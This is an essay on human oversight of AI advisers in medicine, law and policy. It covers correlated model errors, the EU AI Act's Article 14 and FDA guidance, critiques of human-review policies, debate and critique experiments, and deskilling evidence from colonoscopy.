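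Most studies of lawyers and intelligence analysts haven't measured whether AI narrows the range of ideas across a group. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. It lists earlier trials of legal drafting and reading, most of them with law students, but these measured time and quality, not whether lawyers who share a model start making the same arguments. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) recruited 32 working analysts and tested whether they could spot AI-generated images. It didn't measure how many explanations they consider for a piece of evidence.

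### When it helps for everyone to agree

In diagnosis, less variety can be an improvement. If ten doctors see the same patient with a painful leg and a model's output leads all of them to diagnose a clot, their answers have become less diverse, but the patient benefits if the diagnosis is correct. In a study that measured only similarity, this would count as a loss.

Variety is worth more when a group needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest, as in product design or choosing what to research. Even then, better ideas can make up for having fewer. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, 2.5% of the students' ideas and 17.5% of GPT-4's were among the top tenth. If those rates applied to the ten experts with three ideas each, and each idea's chance were independent, the chance of at least one top idea among their 30 would be 1 − 0.975³⁰, or 53%. If each expert replaced one idea with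 one of the same two from the model, the group would have only 22 different ideas, but the chance would rise to 1 − 0.975²⁰ × 0.825², or 59%.

The swap helps this group because it loses only ten ideas. A hundred experts would give up a hundred ideas for the same two, and at these rates any group with more than 15 members ends up worse off. Experts would presumably drop their weakest ideas first, which would raise that limit. But a whole profession has thousands of members, so the swap could still leave the field worse off.

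Agreement is also a problem in diagnosis, because doctors who follow the same model repeat its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors working alone miss 10% of patients with unusual diseases. A model recognises 95% of these diseases but never the other 5%, and every doctor follows it. If the diseases are equally common, the share of patients missed falls from 10% to 5%, but every hospital now misses the same few diseases. A second doctor working alone, with errors independent of the first's, would have cut the original 10% to 1%, while one using the same model would leave the 5% unchanged. In this example, the model therefore improves diagnosis for patients who see one doctor but worsens it for those who see two.

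Using several models would help only if they fail on different cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns, in its discussion of hypothesis generation, that models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same errors. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models made highly correlated forecasts, and that the best combinations used accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4's contribution was unusually large because its forecasts were less like the others'.

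A mistake that a whole profession shares is also hard to notice, because no colleague disagrees. Peer review is supposed to catch such mistakes in science, but reviewers use these models too. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI-written reviews are already changing the standards that reviewers apply to all papers, including those produced without AI.

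## What this means for people who oversee AI advisors

Hospitals that use an AI model to suggest diagnoses usually rely on a doctor to catch its mistakes. Some mistakes are visible in the answer itself, such as citing a fever the patient doesn't have. But suppose a patient's leg is painful because of a blood clot, and the model diagnoses cellulitis without mentioning clots. It points out, correctly, that the skin is warm and red. The doctor can confirm both symptoms and still miss the error, because noticing it requires thinking of a clot and asking about recent surgery. Anything that leads reviewers to consider fewer explanations therefore makes the model's errors harder to catch.

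A model's suggestions can distract a doctor, and a list of them can draw attention away from what it omits. A model that repeats the doctor's view adds no new hypothesis. If the doctor and the model tend to fail on the same patients, the doctor is least able to help when the model is wrong, and colleagues who use the same model are also less likely to notice the error.

Other conditions, including experience, make the reviewer more effective. A doctor who can still question the patient can find evidence the model never had, and a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answer may think of something it left out. Even a poor recommendation may help if it makes the reviewer look at the case again.

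### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations. The article sets no test of whether this awareness helps overseers catch errors.

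Article 14 requires separate checks by two people only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce the first of them in August 2026 but amended the law that summer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, policing and justice. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. This second group includes AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU made the changes in *Regulation (EU)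 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The same amendments weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now support the development of "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

In the United States, oversight of decision-support software depends on whether it counts as a medical device. The FDA, which regulates these devices, issued its current guidance on such software in January 2026. To avoid regulation as a device, software must meet four criteria. The last is that health care professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they tested it. It also recommends that the software point out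 missing or unexpected patient information. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time for a review. The National Law Review reports that the agency removed most of the language that made such software automatically fail a different criterion, but still considers time pressure for this one. Software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can be exempt from regulation, but software that makes a definitive diagnosis from a scan cannot.

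The FDA's recommendation about missing information would help the patient with the painful leg more than its other recommendations would. A message that nobody has entered a surgical history could prompt the doctor to consider a clot even if the model hadn't suggested one. The other recommendations mainly help doctors check the reasons behind an answer, and that did little to expose errors in the experiments with heatmaps and written reasoning.

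### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that rules like these assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Of the 41 policy documents he reviewed, some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some emphasise officials' freedom to override it, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that none of these approaches was likely to protect people from an algorithm's errors. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and their overrides tended to make decisions worse.

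One reason is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to check it. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. According to the research he cites, training can reduce automation bias but cannot eliminate it.

Green's other objection would apply even if human checks worked fairly well. A promise of human oversight can make a poor system seem safe enough to use, and then shift the blame to the person operating it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

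*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because Article 14 focuses on providers, it does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Awareness of the bias also seems to be a weak safeguard, since the Pakistani physicians were still susceptible to planted errors after training. Warnings attached to individual suggestions look more promising.

The best reply to Green's doubts is that some people can oversee an AI effectively. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2025 finding that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The sepsis physicians studied by Sivaraman and colleagues also improved on the AI's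 poor recommendations, though not significantly on their own unaided decisions. Because this ability varies from person to person, an institution has to find out which of its reviewers have it.

Another reply is that several people can share oversight, so it doesn't depend on one person looking at one case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes and evaluates job applicants but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the software's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Other staff monitor the whole system and can stop the evaluations, while a third group checks compliance and suggests ways to make the system fairer. This division makes sense because a higher error rate for one group is visible only across many applicants. It is also compatible with Green's proposal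 that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the human check works, before they adopt it.

Neither side has much evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### Helping people judge answers they can't check alone

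Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check AI systems that are more capable than they are. In one method, critique, a model writes objections to an answer and a person decides whether they are sound. In another, debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Both methods depend on a flaw being easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out than to find alone. For the painful leg, one copy could argue for cellulitis while the other argued for a clot and pointed out that nobody had asked about surgery. The judge may side with the more persuasive argument even if it is wrong.

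In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged whether claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they consulted a single AI adviser. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, which looks more like persuasion than help.

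A single adviser can be an easy baseline to beat, however, because in some experiments it argues for the wrong answer half the time, so people who simply believe it will be right only half the time. Models in ordinary use are right much more often, which makes deferring to them a better strategy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore tested people who knew that the model was usually right. Their 192 online participants each answered four hard questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion, a kind of one-round debate.

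The participants improved from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit. In an unplanned comparison, the arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong. People who read them also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them more sceptical without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their probability estimates were also slightly less accurate on a standard measure.

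Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 40 of those 72 conversations, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Questioning the model closely can therefore work, but most people still got these questions wrong.

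Recchia and colleagues' second experiment was closer to critique. Participants read GPT-4's long answers and could check them online. Half also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research its claims, which gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

If the finding reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) holds generally, experiments that use weak models as stand-ins for human judges could underestimate how much debate helps people.

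Debate helps people choose between answers that someone has already named, so better arguments can't fix the problem when the right answer is missing. If the two copies argue over cellulitis and gout when the patient has neither, the judge will hear a good case for each wrong diagnosis. An open request for objections is more promising here, since a model might flag a finding that doesn't fit even if it can't produce a better diagnosis.

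Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations were right less often. People may have succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things the model doesn't. For doctors, the longest-lasting advantage of this kind may be what they learn from examining and questioning the patient.

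### Loss of skill

Using AI could also make reviewers worse at the work they are supposed to check. Green cites a 1983 argument that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

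If the whole drop came from doctors losing skill, they missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study was observational, and other things may also have changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or something else lowered detection, such as a different mix of patients.

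Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight a growth, and searched less carefully when it was off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but until then patients would face the same risk of a missed growth. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it.

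A hospital that looks only at doctors' accuracy with AI might not notice such a decline. In the earlier example, the AI is right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the doctor's. Suppose the doctor accepts 90% of its corrections and 10% of its misleading answers. If the doctor's own accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, accuracy with the AI falls only from about 92% to 90%. The 10-point loss becomes obvious only when the AI is unavailable. Having doctors diagnose some cases without it would reveal the problem sooner.

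### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's has mixed effects on accuracy, but the case for it is stronger if the goal is oversight. It gives doctors practice at diagnosing without help, and a hospital can use the recorded answers to check whether the doctors' skills are declining.

Some evidence supports asking the model for objections. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' scores rose much more often than they fell after GPT-4 criticised their answers, and arguments for both sides helped Recchia's participants when the model was wrong. Because models tend to echo their users, doctors would do better to ask for the case against each diagnosis without revealing which one they favour. But a model can write fluent objections to a correct diagnosis, so this works only if the doctor can judge whether the objections are sound.

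A second model can show where the first may be wrong, but it helps less when both make the same errors. Suppose each model is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and both are wrong in 3 of the same cases, where they give the same answer. They will disagree in 4 cases, and the first model will be wrong in 2 of them. A doctor who reviews only those 4 cases can find 2 of the first model's 5 errors, but will miss the other 3 because the models agree on them. A hospital should measure how often the models make the same errors before it relies on their agreement.

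The most direct way to find out whether reviewers notice mistakes is to plant some. A hospital could occasionally put a wrong suggestion into a practice case, or into a real one with a safeguard that corrects it before anyone acts on it. The trials by Qazi's group show that researchers can measure reviewers this way, but not that regular tests would make reviewers more vigilant. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, so results for a whole department will be more reliable than results for one doctor. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's real ones, or the test will measure the wrong skill.

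Another proposal is for the AI to withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, note that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that resolving a contradiction takes time. They designed an adviser that learns each expert's strengths and how that expert responds to advice, and gives advice only when the expected benefit justifies the time. In simulations using real data, it added more value than standard advisers and avoided making experts' decisions worse. Real experts may misinterpret the missing advice, as clinicians seem to have done when Jabbour and colleagues hid doubtful predictions.

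### When the AI alone is more accurate

As models improve, people disagree about whether a human should still check their answers. The case against checking relies on experiments in which it made results worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people, but better than either alone when the people were more accurate.

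A simple condition explains why review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *e* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if

*e*(1 − *p*) > *wp*

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the model answered 75% of questions correctly. To beat it, participants had to correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they got its right answers wrong. The reported figures imply that participants ended up right on about 38% of the questions the model got wrong, and wrong on about 18% of those it got right. They gained 9 points and lost 13, so they finished 4 points behind the model. If an AI is right 99% of the time, the first rate must be 99 times the second to break even. A reviewer who changes just one in 200 of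 its right answers to a wrong one would have to correct about half of its errors.

But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and supporters of human review are often most worried about rare catastrophic ones. Suppose the reviewer of the 99% AI catches only a fifth of its errors and still spoils one in 200 right answers. Accuracy falls, but review is worthwhile if the errors it prevents are on average at least 2.5 times as harmful as those it introduces. A missed blood clot could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary scan. This argument works only if reviewers catch the dangerous errors, and they get little practice with rare ones. A hospital could give them a checklist of dangerous diseases to rule out, though errors involving other diseases would remain hard to notice.

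Reviewers can also do less damage if they don't have to overrule the AI. A doctor who suspects a clot when the AI says cellulitis can order an ultrasound instead of changing the diagnosis. If the AI was right, the patient has had an unnecessary scan but still gets the right treatment. This keeps *w* low, but it requires more tests.

Many people also want to keep a person involved because they think someone should be responsible for a decision that could end a patient's life or take away a defendant's freedom, even if a machine would decide correctly more often. Green replies that oversight policies often hold the wrong person responsible. A doctor with too little time or information to check a diagnosis has little control over it. Holding the hospital and the developer responsible for choosing and testing the system would not require a doctor to approve every answer. But patients may still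 want a person who can explain the decision and hear their objections.

A hospital could also limit doctors' review to cases in which two models disagree, important information is missing or a mistake would be especially dangerous. If the AI is right in only 60% of these cases, a reviewer needs an *e* 1.5 times as large as *w*, which is far more achievable than 99 times. This selection would miss errors that both models make confidently, so doctors would also need to diagnose a random sample of the remaining cases without seeing the AI's answer.
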